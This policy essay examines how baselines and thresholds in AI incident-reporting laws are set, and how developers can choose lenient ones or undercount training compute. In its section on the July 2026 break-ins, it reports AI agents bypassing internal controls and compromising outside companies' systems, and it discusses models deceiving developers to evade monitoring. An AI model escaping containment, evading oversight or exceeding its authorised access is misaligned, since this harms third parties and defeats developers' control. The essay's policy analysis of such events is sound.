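# Setting baselines for AI reporting obligations, and the incentive to set them lenient

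## What a baseline does in a reporting duty

An AI reporting obligation is a legal duty on a company that builds advanced AI models to tell the public, or a public body, about certain events, test results or risks. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws as built around transparency, safety documents and incident reporting. No company could usefully report everything that happens with its models, so each duty needs a point at which it begins to apply. Often that point is relative. For example, a duty may depend on whether a risk has increased, incidents have become more frequent, or AI research has sped up. The baseline is the level against which such a change is measured.

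Whoever picks the baseline can change which facts trigger a report. Under several of these laws, the developer that would have to report also picks at least part of the baseline.

### The parts of the duty

A reporting duty with a baseline has five parts. The first is the quantity being measured, such as incidents per month or a model's score on a test. The second is the baseline, which is the reference value or situation the measurement is compared with. The third is the trigger, the point at which a report is due, which a rule may state as an absolute number or as a distance from the baseline. The fourth and fifth are the party that reports and the body that receives the report.

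In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study for the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) divide the task slightly differently. They say the designer of a reporting system must specify which events to report, what information to give about them, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. They advise starting with a narrow list of events, because overly inclusive criteria in other fields have risked burying important reports among unimportant ones. They don't list the baseline separately. It is part of the definition of a reportable event, where it is easy to miss in a statute.

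California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by the legislation archive AGORA, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The definition doesn't give a baseline for this increase, so a developer that catches its model deceiving it has to choose one before it can know whether it must report.

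### Three kinds of reference point

The simplest reference point is a coverage threshold, the figure that decides which developers and models a law applies to. Frontier models are, loosely, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. That definition is hard to apply in court, so legislators use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step such as one multiplication. California's definition, on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, covers a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

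Here the baseline and the trigger are the same number, and applying it doesn't require imagining a counterfactual. But the number is a weak measure of danger. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) widely agreed that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, although some valued it because outsiders can verify it.

A risk baseline is harder to define because it compares a world with the model to some world without it. SB 53 sets one in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information a model provides if the public can get substantially the same information from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model of the kind that underlies chatbots). The baseline therefore includes textbooks but not rival developers' chatbots.

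Developers have written more detailed risk baselines into their safety frameworks, the documents that state their tests, safeguards and capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a described level of model ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards or disclosures are due. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and quotes many of the baselines. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind, in its counterpart, measures the added harm against a baseline without generative AI. Both companies compare their new model with a world before modern chatbots rather than with the chatbots already on sale.

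The third kind is a rate-of-progress baseline, the normal pace of AI development. METR finds that automated AI research, in which models speed up the field by doing research at the level of a human expert, is among the most common threat models in these frameworks. To say that progress has accelerated, somebody must first decide how to measure progress and which years count as normal. A company can get its compute count right by careful bookkeeping, but even with perfect records it would have to choose a baseline for the pace of research, because there is no agreed figure.

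### Twenty-two incidents

The choice of baseline can determine whether a firm must report a given number of incidents. Suppose a law requires a firm to report any month in which incidents involving its model exceed twice the baseline, or normal number, and the firm counts 22 in March. It must report if the baseline is 10, because the trigger is then 20, but not if the baseline is 14, which raises the trigger to 28.

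Written out, a report is due when

*N > k × B*

where *N* is the number of incidents counted, *k* the multiple and *B* the baseline. A firm that wants fewer reports can work on any of the three. It can raise *B*, as above. It can raise *k*: with normal at 10 and a multiple of 2.5, the trigger is 25, and March again passes without a report. Or it can leave the rule alone and lower *N* by measuring less thoroughly. If its staff look into only four-fifths of the complaints that reach them, they will find about 18 of the 22 incidents, and 18 is below 20.

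If the firm works out its baseline from its own past counts, looking less hard for incidents helps it avoid reporting only if the firm starts doing so after the baseline is set. Had it always caught four-fifths of incidents, its baseline would have been 8 and its trigger 16, so the 18 it found in March would be reportable.

It also works in reverse, which is awkward for honest firms. Suppose a firm used to catch 4 of the 10 incidents that occurred each month, and has a baseline of 4 and a trigger of 8. If it improves its monitoring and catches all 10, it owes a report although nothing has got worse. The firm has a good reason to ask for a higher baseline, but an outsider who sees only the request cannot easily tell it from an attempt to avoid the duty.

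Inadequate measurement is a realistic concern. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with some mandatory reporting systems, such as the one for adverse reactions to vaccines. They add that reports can be accurate only if the reporting party is equipped to monitor for the event.

### Why lenient does not mean dishonest

A baseline is lenient if it makes a report less likely than another defensible baseline would on the same facts. The definition can't depend on motive, because 10 and 14 could both be reasonable estimates of what is normal.

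Suppose the firm averaged 6 incidents a month in the first half of last year and 14 a month in the second half, after a surge in users. The average for the whole year is 10. Choosing 14 as the baseline is lenient, even though an engineer at the firm could honestly argue that the lower figure reflects a much smaller product. An official could reply, just as honestly, that the public suffers the incidents however many users there are, and that growth is what increased the risk.

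Real developers have the same argument on a larger scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to set the level of risk from which a developer measures. One is to use the level at a particular date, say 2023, and never adjust it. This gives a clear and consistent benchmark, but it could handicap a careful developer whose rivals take fewer precautions. It also ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. The other is to measure what a new model adds to whatever is already possible. This takes later changes into account, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small additions, none large enough to cross a threshold, add up to a large one. The Forum's members are frontier developers, so it isn't neutral, but it gives the objections to both methods and calls the choice between them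 an open question.

The incident rule illustrates risk creep. If the firm recalculates normal every month as the average of the previous three months, and incidents grow by 10% a month, each month's count is only about 1.2 times normal, far short of the doubling that triggers a report. The firm never reports, even with accurate records, although its monthly incidents more than triple in a year.

For this reason, a ban on false statements does little to prevent leniency. SB 53 forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A firm that made up the figure of 14 would presumably break that rule, but one that averaged its last six months presumably would not.

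A duty much like the invented one is in force for medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires a manufacturer to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may lead to unacceptable risks to health. The baseline is the "foreseeable frequency or severity" of such incidents, as specified in the device's technical documentation and product information. The manufacturer also chooses the statistical method and the observation period. In the terms of the example, it influences *B*, *k* and how *N* is counted. National authorities may make their own assessments of the reports they receive, but a manufacturer that finds no significant increase sends no report.

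Under the European Commission's draft guidance, *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024), the manufacturer compares its counts with threshold values from its own risk analysis. Once it has analysed an unforeseen type of incident and updated its files, that type becomes "expected", and the manufacturer puts a number on it for use in spotting later trends. This is reasonable, because a firm cannot track a trend in something it has never quantified, but it also makes a previously unforeseen type of incident part of the baseline.

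### How developers came to write their own thresholds

The thresholds began as voluntary documents. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and companies began publishing such policies that September. Anthropic and OpenAI both had one by the end of the year. In these policies, a company described the AI abilities that would worry it and the precautions it would then take, in effect setting rules for itself. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would itself consider risks intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on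 severe AI risks* records that 27 nations also agreed to work on shared thresholds, but the companies' commitments did not depend on the governments finishing that work. Four more companies later joined the commitments, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds.

Legislators then built on what the companies had written. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier text of the bill "does not prescribe any particular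 standards" for the developers' plans. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also lets signatories define their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. New York and Illinois will have their own requirements for frameworks and incident reports from the start of 2027, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A threshold that a company first wrote to decide when to tighten its own safeguards can now affect what it must disclose by law. In California the company may still rewrite that threshold, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

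## Deciding what the law fixes and what the developer may set

Drafters of a reporting duty can write each reference point into the statute, let a public body set it, or leave it to the developer. California, New York and Illinois have made almost the same choices, because New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California's SB 53.

New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a much-changed one in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, which includes one chamber's amendments, doesn't require developers to publish a safety framework until January 2028, a year after the rest takes effect (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial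 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

### What the three states settled

All three statutes use California's coverage figures for compute and revenue. New York's original act defined a large developer by compute, and the amendment substituted revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The statutes also fix how much harm counts as catastrophic. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control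 of its developer or user.

But none of the three contains a figure for dangerous capability. A framework only has to describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing" its own thresholds, and nothing in AGORA's copy of SB 53 limits how high those thresholds may be. The developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. That is a weak constraint, because industry best practice consists largely of developers' own frameworks.

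The developer also decides when a changed model needs a new transparency report. It must publish one before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, and its framework describes how it determines what is substantial. The baseline is the developer's own earlier model. A developer that updates its model every few weeks could treat each update as minor, and the model could change a great deal over a year without a new report.

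The states differ over who can set the schedule for reporting on internal use, meaning a company's own use of its models, often before release. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from such use. In California they do so every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". The New York State Senate's text of the amending bill also allows another schedule, but only one "agreed upon by the office", a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois likewise requires its emergency management agency to agree to another schedule.

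Public bodies can otherwise set little. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a definition applies. It is not required to do the same for capability thresholds or incidents, and only the legislature can act on its advice. New York's office has more power. It may adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could probably use these powers to make every developer report its results against a common baseline, but it could not rewrite the statutory definition of an incident.

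| Reference point | Who sets it | Where the states differ |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and revenue that bring a developer in | Statute | California's Department of Technology recommends updates |
| Size of a catastrophe | Statute | No difference |
| Capability thresholds | Developer | New York requires a description "in detail" |
| When a model is "substantially modified" | Developer | No difference |
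| Schedule of internal-use summaries | Statute (three months), unless the developer has another schedule | The agency must agree to another schedule in New York and Illinois, but not in California |
| "Materially increased" catastrophic risk | Nobody, so the developer decides first | No difference |

This division fits poorly with the reasons the legislatures gave for acting. California's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and New York's use nearly the same words about disclosures. The laws make reporting mandatory but do much less to standardise it, since two developers with identical models can choose different thresholds, publish different conclusions and both comply.

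### The European Union's mixture

The EU's AI Act applies its heavier duties from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). A model above that level counts as having "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. The European Commission may change the threshold and may designate models below it as well. The Act therefore gives a public body more control over which models are covered than any of the three states does.

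The EU also relies on developers to define the level of danger, through the risk tiers they set for themselves under its Code of Practice. The Code, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, also contains a kind of baseline that the American statutes lack. If a signatory can show that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk, it need not bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk.

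The reference model can be one of the company's own, but the Code attaches conditions. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment itself, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The new model may not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. These conditions should prevent a company from building a long chain of models, each excused because it resembles the last, while risk gradually increases. The weakness is that a signatory can use a model older than the Code as its reference even if nobody ever assessed that model to the Code's standard.

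### Which incident triggers need a judgement

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's categories require actual harm. In those, a developer may have to argue about what caused the harm, but it doesn't need a baseline to determine whether someone has died.

These triggers are clear, but they come late. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and nobody is hurt, the theft isn't a critical safety incident. A model's escape from its developer's control doesn't count either, unless it injures someone or also meets the test for deception.

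Only the deception category can give a warning before harm occurs, and it depends on judgement at every step. The developer has to choose a baseline for the increase in risk, decide whether the model's techniques were deceptive, and decide whether the exclusion for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" applies. The statutes can be read to allow a comparison with the developer's own estimate from the day before or with the risk from every other model on the market, and a developer will find an increase more easily with the first.

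The deadlines differ more than the definitions. California gives the developer 15 days from when it discovers the incident, so a developer still debating whether the risk has materially increased could argue that it has not yet discovered one. New York and Illinois give the developer 72 hours from when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This is better drafting, because a company can't put off the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. But the wording still doesn't set the baseline against which the company must judge whether the risk has increased.

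### The July 2026 break-ins

Two real cases show why this matters. In July 2026, OpenAI said its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. CNA described both in a September explainer on what American law requires developers to disclose.

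New York's and Illinois' laws were not yet in force, which leaves SB 53. Neither company's case, as CNA describes it, involved a death, an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the harm-based categories don't apply. If the models were above the compute threshold, a report would have been due only if the events fitted the deception category.

OpenAI's agents clearly got around its controls. It is less clear that they deceived OpenAI, because an agent can escape through a flaw in its confinement without misleading anyone. The case for deception is much stronger if they hid what they were doing from the company's monitoring. Anthropic's models may be further from meeting the definition, because a model that is told to attack a practice target and breaks into a real company by mistake hasn't obviously tricked its developer.

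The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply. According to METR's account of August 2026, the OpenAI agents were in a cyber evaluation at the time. Such a test is designed to elicit hacking, and it would be a stretch to read it as designed to elicit deception of the developer. A company's lawyer could still argue that a test which invites a model to defeat security controls also invites it to deceive the developer.

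The last condition is an increase in risk. Before July, a developer might have thought it unlikely that its agents would leave their test environment and attack an outside company. The break-in showed a materially higher risk than that baseline. If the baseline is instead the risk from comparable models at other companies, the developer could say that the break-in revealed an ability everyone's models already had, and so did not show an increase in risk.

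So SB 53 arguably required a report from OpenAI and, less clearly, from Anthropic, though either company could reasonably have argued that it didn't. The public can't tell whether either filed one, because the state's public records law doesn't cover these reports. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year, beginning in January 2027. Separately, if either company assessed the catastrophic risk from its internal use of the models after July, it owed the office a summary on whatever schedule it had given.

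Other American rules cover such events only incidentally. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine that it is material to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. CNA concludes that without such a trigger, a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public. The EU Code's trigger probably fits such events better. It asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, so they must judge whether a breach is serious but need not estimate catastrophic risk.

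### What each law punishes

In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. New York and Illinois punish the same conduct with up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois also punishes large developers that fail to obtain the annual audit it requires from 2028. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents in all three states but don't face these penalties.

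The fines are small relative to revenue. For a company that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. New York's original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

None of the three states punishes a developer just for setting a weak threshold. A developer could promise extra safeguards only once its model can design and produce a new pathogen without human help. If it publishes that threshold, tests for it and acts on the result, it has complied, even if every rival would act at a much lower level of ability.

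An Attorney General would have to challenge such a threshold indirectly. The penalty clause covers failure to publish a "compliant document", and the framework's thresholds are supposed to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state could argue that a threshold set far above the point of danger does not identify such models, so the document is not compliant. It could also rely on the ban on misleading statements. If a company's own staff had warned in writing that the threshold was useless, the company could hardly claim that it made its public assurances in good faith. These arguments might work in an extreme case, but they would not work against a developer that chose the more lenient of two defensible baselines.

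The penalty for breaking one's own framework makes matters slightly worse, because a developer that promises less has less to break.

New York's original RAISE Act would have prohibited deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes. A court could then have found a deployment unlawful even if the developer had followed its own thresholds. The amended act doesn't include this prohibition.

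The EU retains a similar power. The AI Act itself obliges developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In principle, the Commission could treat a lenient risk tier as a failure to mitigate, regardless of what the company promised in its framework. But it would have to show that the tier was inadequate, and the Code provides few fixed standards to measure it against.

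### A classified benchmark

The US federal government has tried a different arrangement, in which officials set the reference point and keep it secret. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

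Developers can then ask whether a model in development qualifies, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. All this is voluntary, so the order creates no duty to report and no penalty. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Under the order, officials set the threshold and keep it secret, so a developer can't choose a lenient one and would find it harder to train a model to score just below it. But a developer also can't predict whether its model will qualify, and nobody outside government can judge whether the threshold is lenient. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't address biological weapons or the pace of AI research.

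De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that officials should review powerful models before release but objects to the secrecy. She points out that the government has for decades published export control thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She wants the same approach for AI models, with a public screen based on compute or capability followed by secret tests. She also doubts that the process has been as voluntary as the order suggests. In its first two months, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks.

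### Federal bills in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws of the bills still pending in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It uses the states' figure of 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists its main duties as incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, or its use, if the Secretary finds "an imminent catastrophic risk". In that emergency, at least, a public official would make the judgement that the states leave to the developer.

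As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations in these areas. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in force. Obernolte has not signed on to her changes, and she may proceed without him, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The revision would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Someone would have to define how much involvement counts as "little", but Trahan has not released the full text, so it isn't known who.

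Other proposals have the same difficulty. Crowell & Moring describe a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell under which developers would promptly report "unsafe" recursive self-improvement, among other incidents. They also describe the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which defines superintelligence partly by a system's ability to accelerate AI research and development, something today's systems arguably already do. If the final text doesn't specify how much acceleration counts, and compared with what, someone else will have to decide both.

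Senate negotiators have been working on a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Their draft would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). One proposal that CNA describes would let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence of a company's precautions. Under a duty of care, a company that set a weak threshold could be challenged directly on whether its precautions were reasonable, and following its own framework would not by itself show that they were.

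A discussion draft in the House, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state AI laws for three years. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by January, when the new Congress meets, will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a Republican president will still have the veto, so state laws will probably remain the main source of American reporting duties for some time.

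### How much discretion is worth keeping

The best argument for letting developers set reference points is that legislators would set them badly. For example, De Mooy notes that more efficient algorithms erode compute thresholds, that developers can structure their work to stay below them, and that cheap further training can change what a model can do without crossing them. A capability threshold in a statute could go out of date even faster. According to Keith's report of a December panel, Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected to a three-year ban on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The same objection applies to a threshold that a legislature takes three years to amend.

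Developers also know more, because they have the test results, see how people use their models, and can tell whether a score reflects real ability or a quirk of the test. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a first step on this basis, one that begins with structured transparency and builds the evidence for later rules without freezing the technology.

That defence depends on the evidence being usable, and self-set thresholds make it less usable. If one company measures added risk against the tools of 2021 and another measures it against a rival's latest chatbot, a regulator can't compare their reports to tell which model is more dangerous. The companies are also assessing their own models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient".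 The report's example was the tobacco industry, whose companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for stronger regulation, but the warning comes from the report that California's legislature drew on for SB 53.

The arguments for discretion are strong for some reference points and weak for others. Legislators lack the expertise and access needed to design a test for biological skills and decide what score is alarming, but they need neither to decide whether a model should be compared with textbooks or with other chatbots. SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information settles a similar question in one line that needs no update when a new model comes out. A legislature could also fix the baseline for "materially increased" risk in the incident definition, for example by tying it to the developer's last published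 assessment. The developer would still control its tests but could no longer choose the comparison after an incident.

The pace of AI research is harder to fix in law, because any figure for normal progress would soon be out of date. It would make more sense to leave the figure to a body that can revise it without new legislation. Of the three states, only New York has created an office with rulemaking powers broad enough to do this.

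## Setting and counting the coverage threshold

The law fixes the compute thresholds at 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the three states. But each developer estimates how much compute its own model took, and the estimate depends on what it counts.

### Where the numbers come from

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no machine-learning research has found that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. They are discussing the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Most of the bill's supporters defended the threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. In effect, it was itself a baseline, set somewhat above the best models of early 2024.

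The EU also has a lower threshold, at 10^23 operations, above which a model normally counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supports this figure with a list of eight models that have between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and took an estimated 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations each to train. The Commission had proposed an even lower threshold for consultation. It raised the threshold after dropping several smaller models from its list because academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research. That is a fair reason, but it shows that the choice of comparison group can change even a simple numerical threshold.

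The states' $500 million revenue threshold measures whether a company can bear the cost of complying. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of company size, because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build a very influential model, while a large firm in another industry may only be trying AI out. The compute threshold exempts the large firm, but a well-funded laboratory with little revenue can train a model as large as any rival's and face only the lighter duties.

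### What a good proxy needs

Compute and revenue are both proxies for what legislators care about, so each should be judged by how well it serves as one. Bommasani and colleagues consider when a quantity becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Commenting on an earlier version of that study, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that a proxy should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear to the companies concerned and adapt over time.

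Of these measures, compute can be estimated earliest. Developers plan how much they will use before they start training, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP. Test scores are available only after at least some training, and the number of users only after release.

Training compute tracks risk less well than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering. The model did better the more computation it could use on each answer, but a count of training compute leaves that computation out. Ball and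 Ramakrishnan think a smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below 10^26, although it beat many frontier models at coding. Arnold and Bernardo reply that, for any fixed amount of computation spent on answering, the model with more training compute still tends to perform better. Both points can be true, since training compute may still rank models roughly in order of ability even as any particular amount becomes a weaker guide to what a model can do.

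Arnold and Bernardo call training compute difficult to get around, except for models trained on the output of other models. But several people who answered the public consultation alongside the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* thought it easy to game. The survey's experts disagreed more about whether any thresholds should be based on training compute than about any of the other 97 statements. Respondents from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for closer scrutiny (an average of −0.17 on a scale from −2 to 2), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79).

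Any fixed threshold also needs updating, both because algorithms improve and because cheaper chips push unremarkable models over it. The final version of SB 1047 provided only for inflation adjustments. Arnold and Bernardo suggest reviews on a predictable schedule and a clause stating the law's purpose, so that an agency could move the threshold to follow the most advanced models but couldn't use it to regulate ordinary chatbots.

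### How a developer does the sum

The Commission accepts two methods. One works from the design of the model:

*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

where *C* is the training compute, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The other method works from the hardware:

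*C = N × L × H × U*

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* how long they ran, *H* their top speed and *U* the share of that speed they actually achieved. The first three are matters of record. *U* is usually an estimate, and it matters a good deal. Suppose a developer's chips could have performed 2 × 10^26 operations at full speed. If it puts utilisation at 55%, the model took 1.1 × 10^26 and crosses the states' line. At 45% it took 9 × 10^25 and doesn't.

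The Commission tolerates an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, as long as the developer believes in good faith that its estimate is that accurate. A developer that estimated 8 × 10^24 would be within the margin even if the true total were 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU's threshold. The margin is reasonable because a firm that has to estimate before training ends can't be exact, and the Commission expects it to write down its assumptions. But only a developer whose estimate reaches the threshold has to send the Commission its figure and method.

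Bommasani and colleagues see a danger in this sort of arrangement, citing an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which a company's silence could mean either that it was exempt or that it was ignoring the rule. The EU partly remedies this because the Commission can fine a developer that should have come forward but didn't.

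### What the count leaves out

Decisions about what to count in the total matter more than estimation errors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sets out the industry's view of what to count, and the Commission's guidelines set out a regulator's. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) compared the Forum's rules with a draft of the Commission's and argued that both left loopholes. They proposed counting everything the developer spends on the way to the final system, with a few exceptions that the developer must justify.

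| Does this compute count? | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission (final text) | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a teacher model | No, on Casper and colleagues' reading | No | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Not addressed | Yes, unless the data are public | Yes |
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | No | Not if people only learned lessons from them | Yes, with grey areas for basic research |
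| Recomputation to save memory | No | No | Yes |
| Safety testing | Not addressed | No | No, if the developer justifies the exemption |
| Tolerated error | Under 5% from approximations | 30% overall | Reasonable, documented estimates |

Recomputation has the strongest case for being left out of the count. Developers short of memory discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. In the extreme case, this repeats the whole forward pass (the step in which the model makes its prediction), which adds about a third to the work. The Forum argues that recomputation saves memory without making the model more capable. That seems right, since otherwise two identical models could fall on different sides of the threshold because one company's chips had less memory. But a developer that counts from its hardware usage has to estimate how much recomputation to subtract, and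 it has an incentive to estimate high.

Whether to count discarded runs is a harder question. The Forum leaves them out because the final model contains no information taken explicitly from them. But developers use what they learn from these experiments. Denain and Wu describe the final run as the last step in a long process of exploration, which also includes generating data and training models that the company never releases. Their Epoch AI essay, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, supports the claim in its title with new evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A count limited to the final run therefore omits most of the computing that went into the research.

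The omitted part may not belong in the total. One experiment may inform five later models, and Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity about where to assign it is unavoidable. Counting experiments would also require a higher threshold. The Commission based its 10^23 line on estimates of training runs alone, so a rule that added years of experiments but kept the same number would cover much smaller models than the Commission intended.

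It is easier to tell whether later reinforcement learning counts. In this training, a model practises tasks and the behaviour that scores well is strengthened. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, so later training adds to the total and can push a model over the threshold after its release. The answers a model generates while practising are presumably synthetic data, so they would count even if the developer discards most of them. The separate models that score the answers don't count. In mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that training after the first phase took 10–20% of the total, and many observers expected the share to grow. If the share were 15%, a developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training would finish at about 1.06 × 10^26, so counting only pre-training would wrongly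 put the model below the states' threshold.

The Forum also wants to limit reporting where several variants of one model exceed a threshold. Developers would report only on the best variant in each six-month period, using their own overall judgement to decide which is best. This would avoid a lot of repetitive paperwork. However, the variant with the best general scores need not be the riskiest, and a version with extra training in biology or hacking could go unreported because its general scores are lower.

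### The distillation loophole

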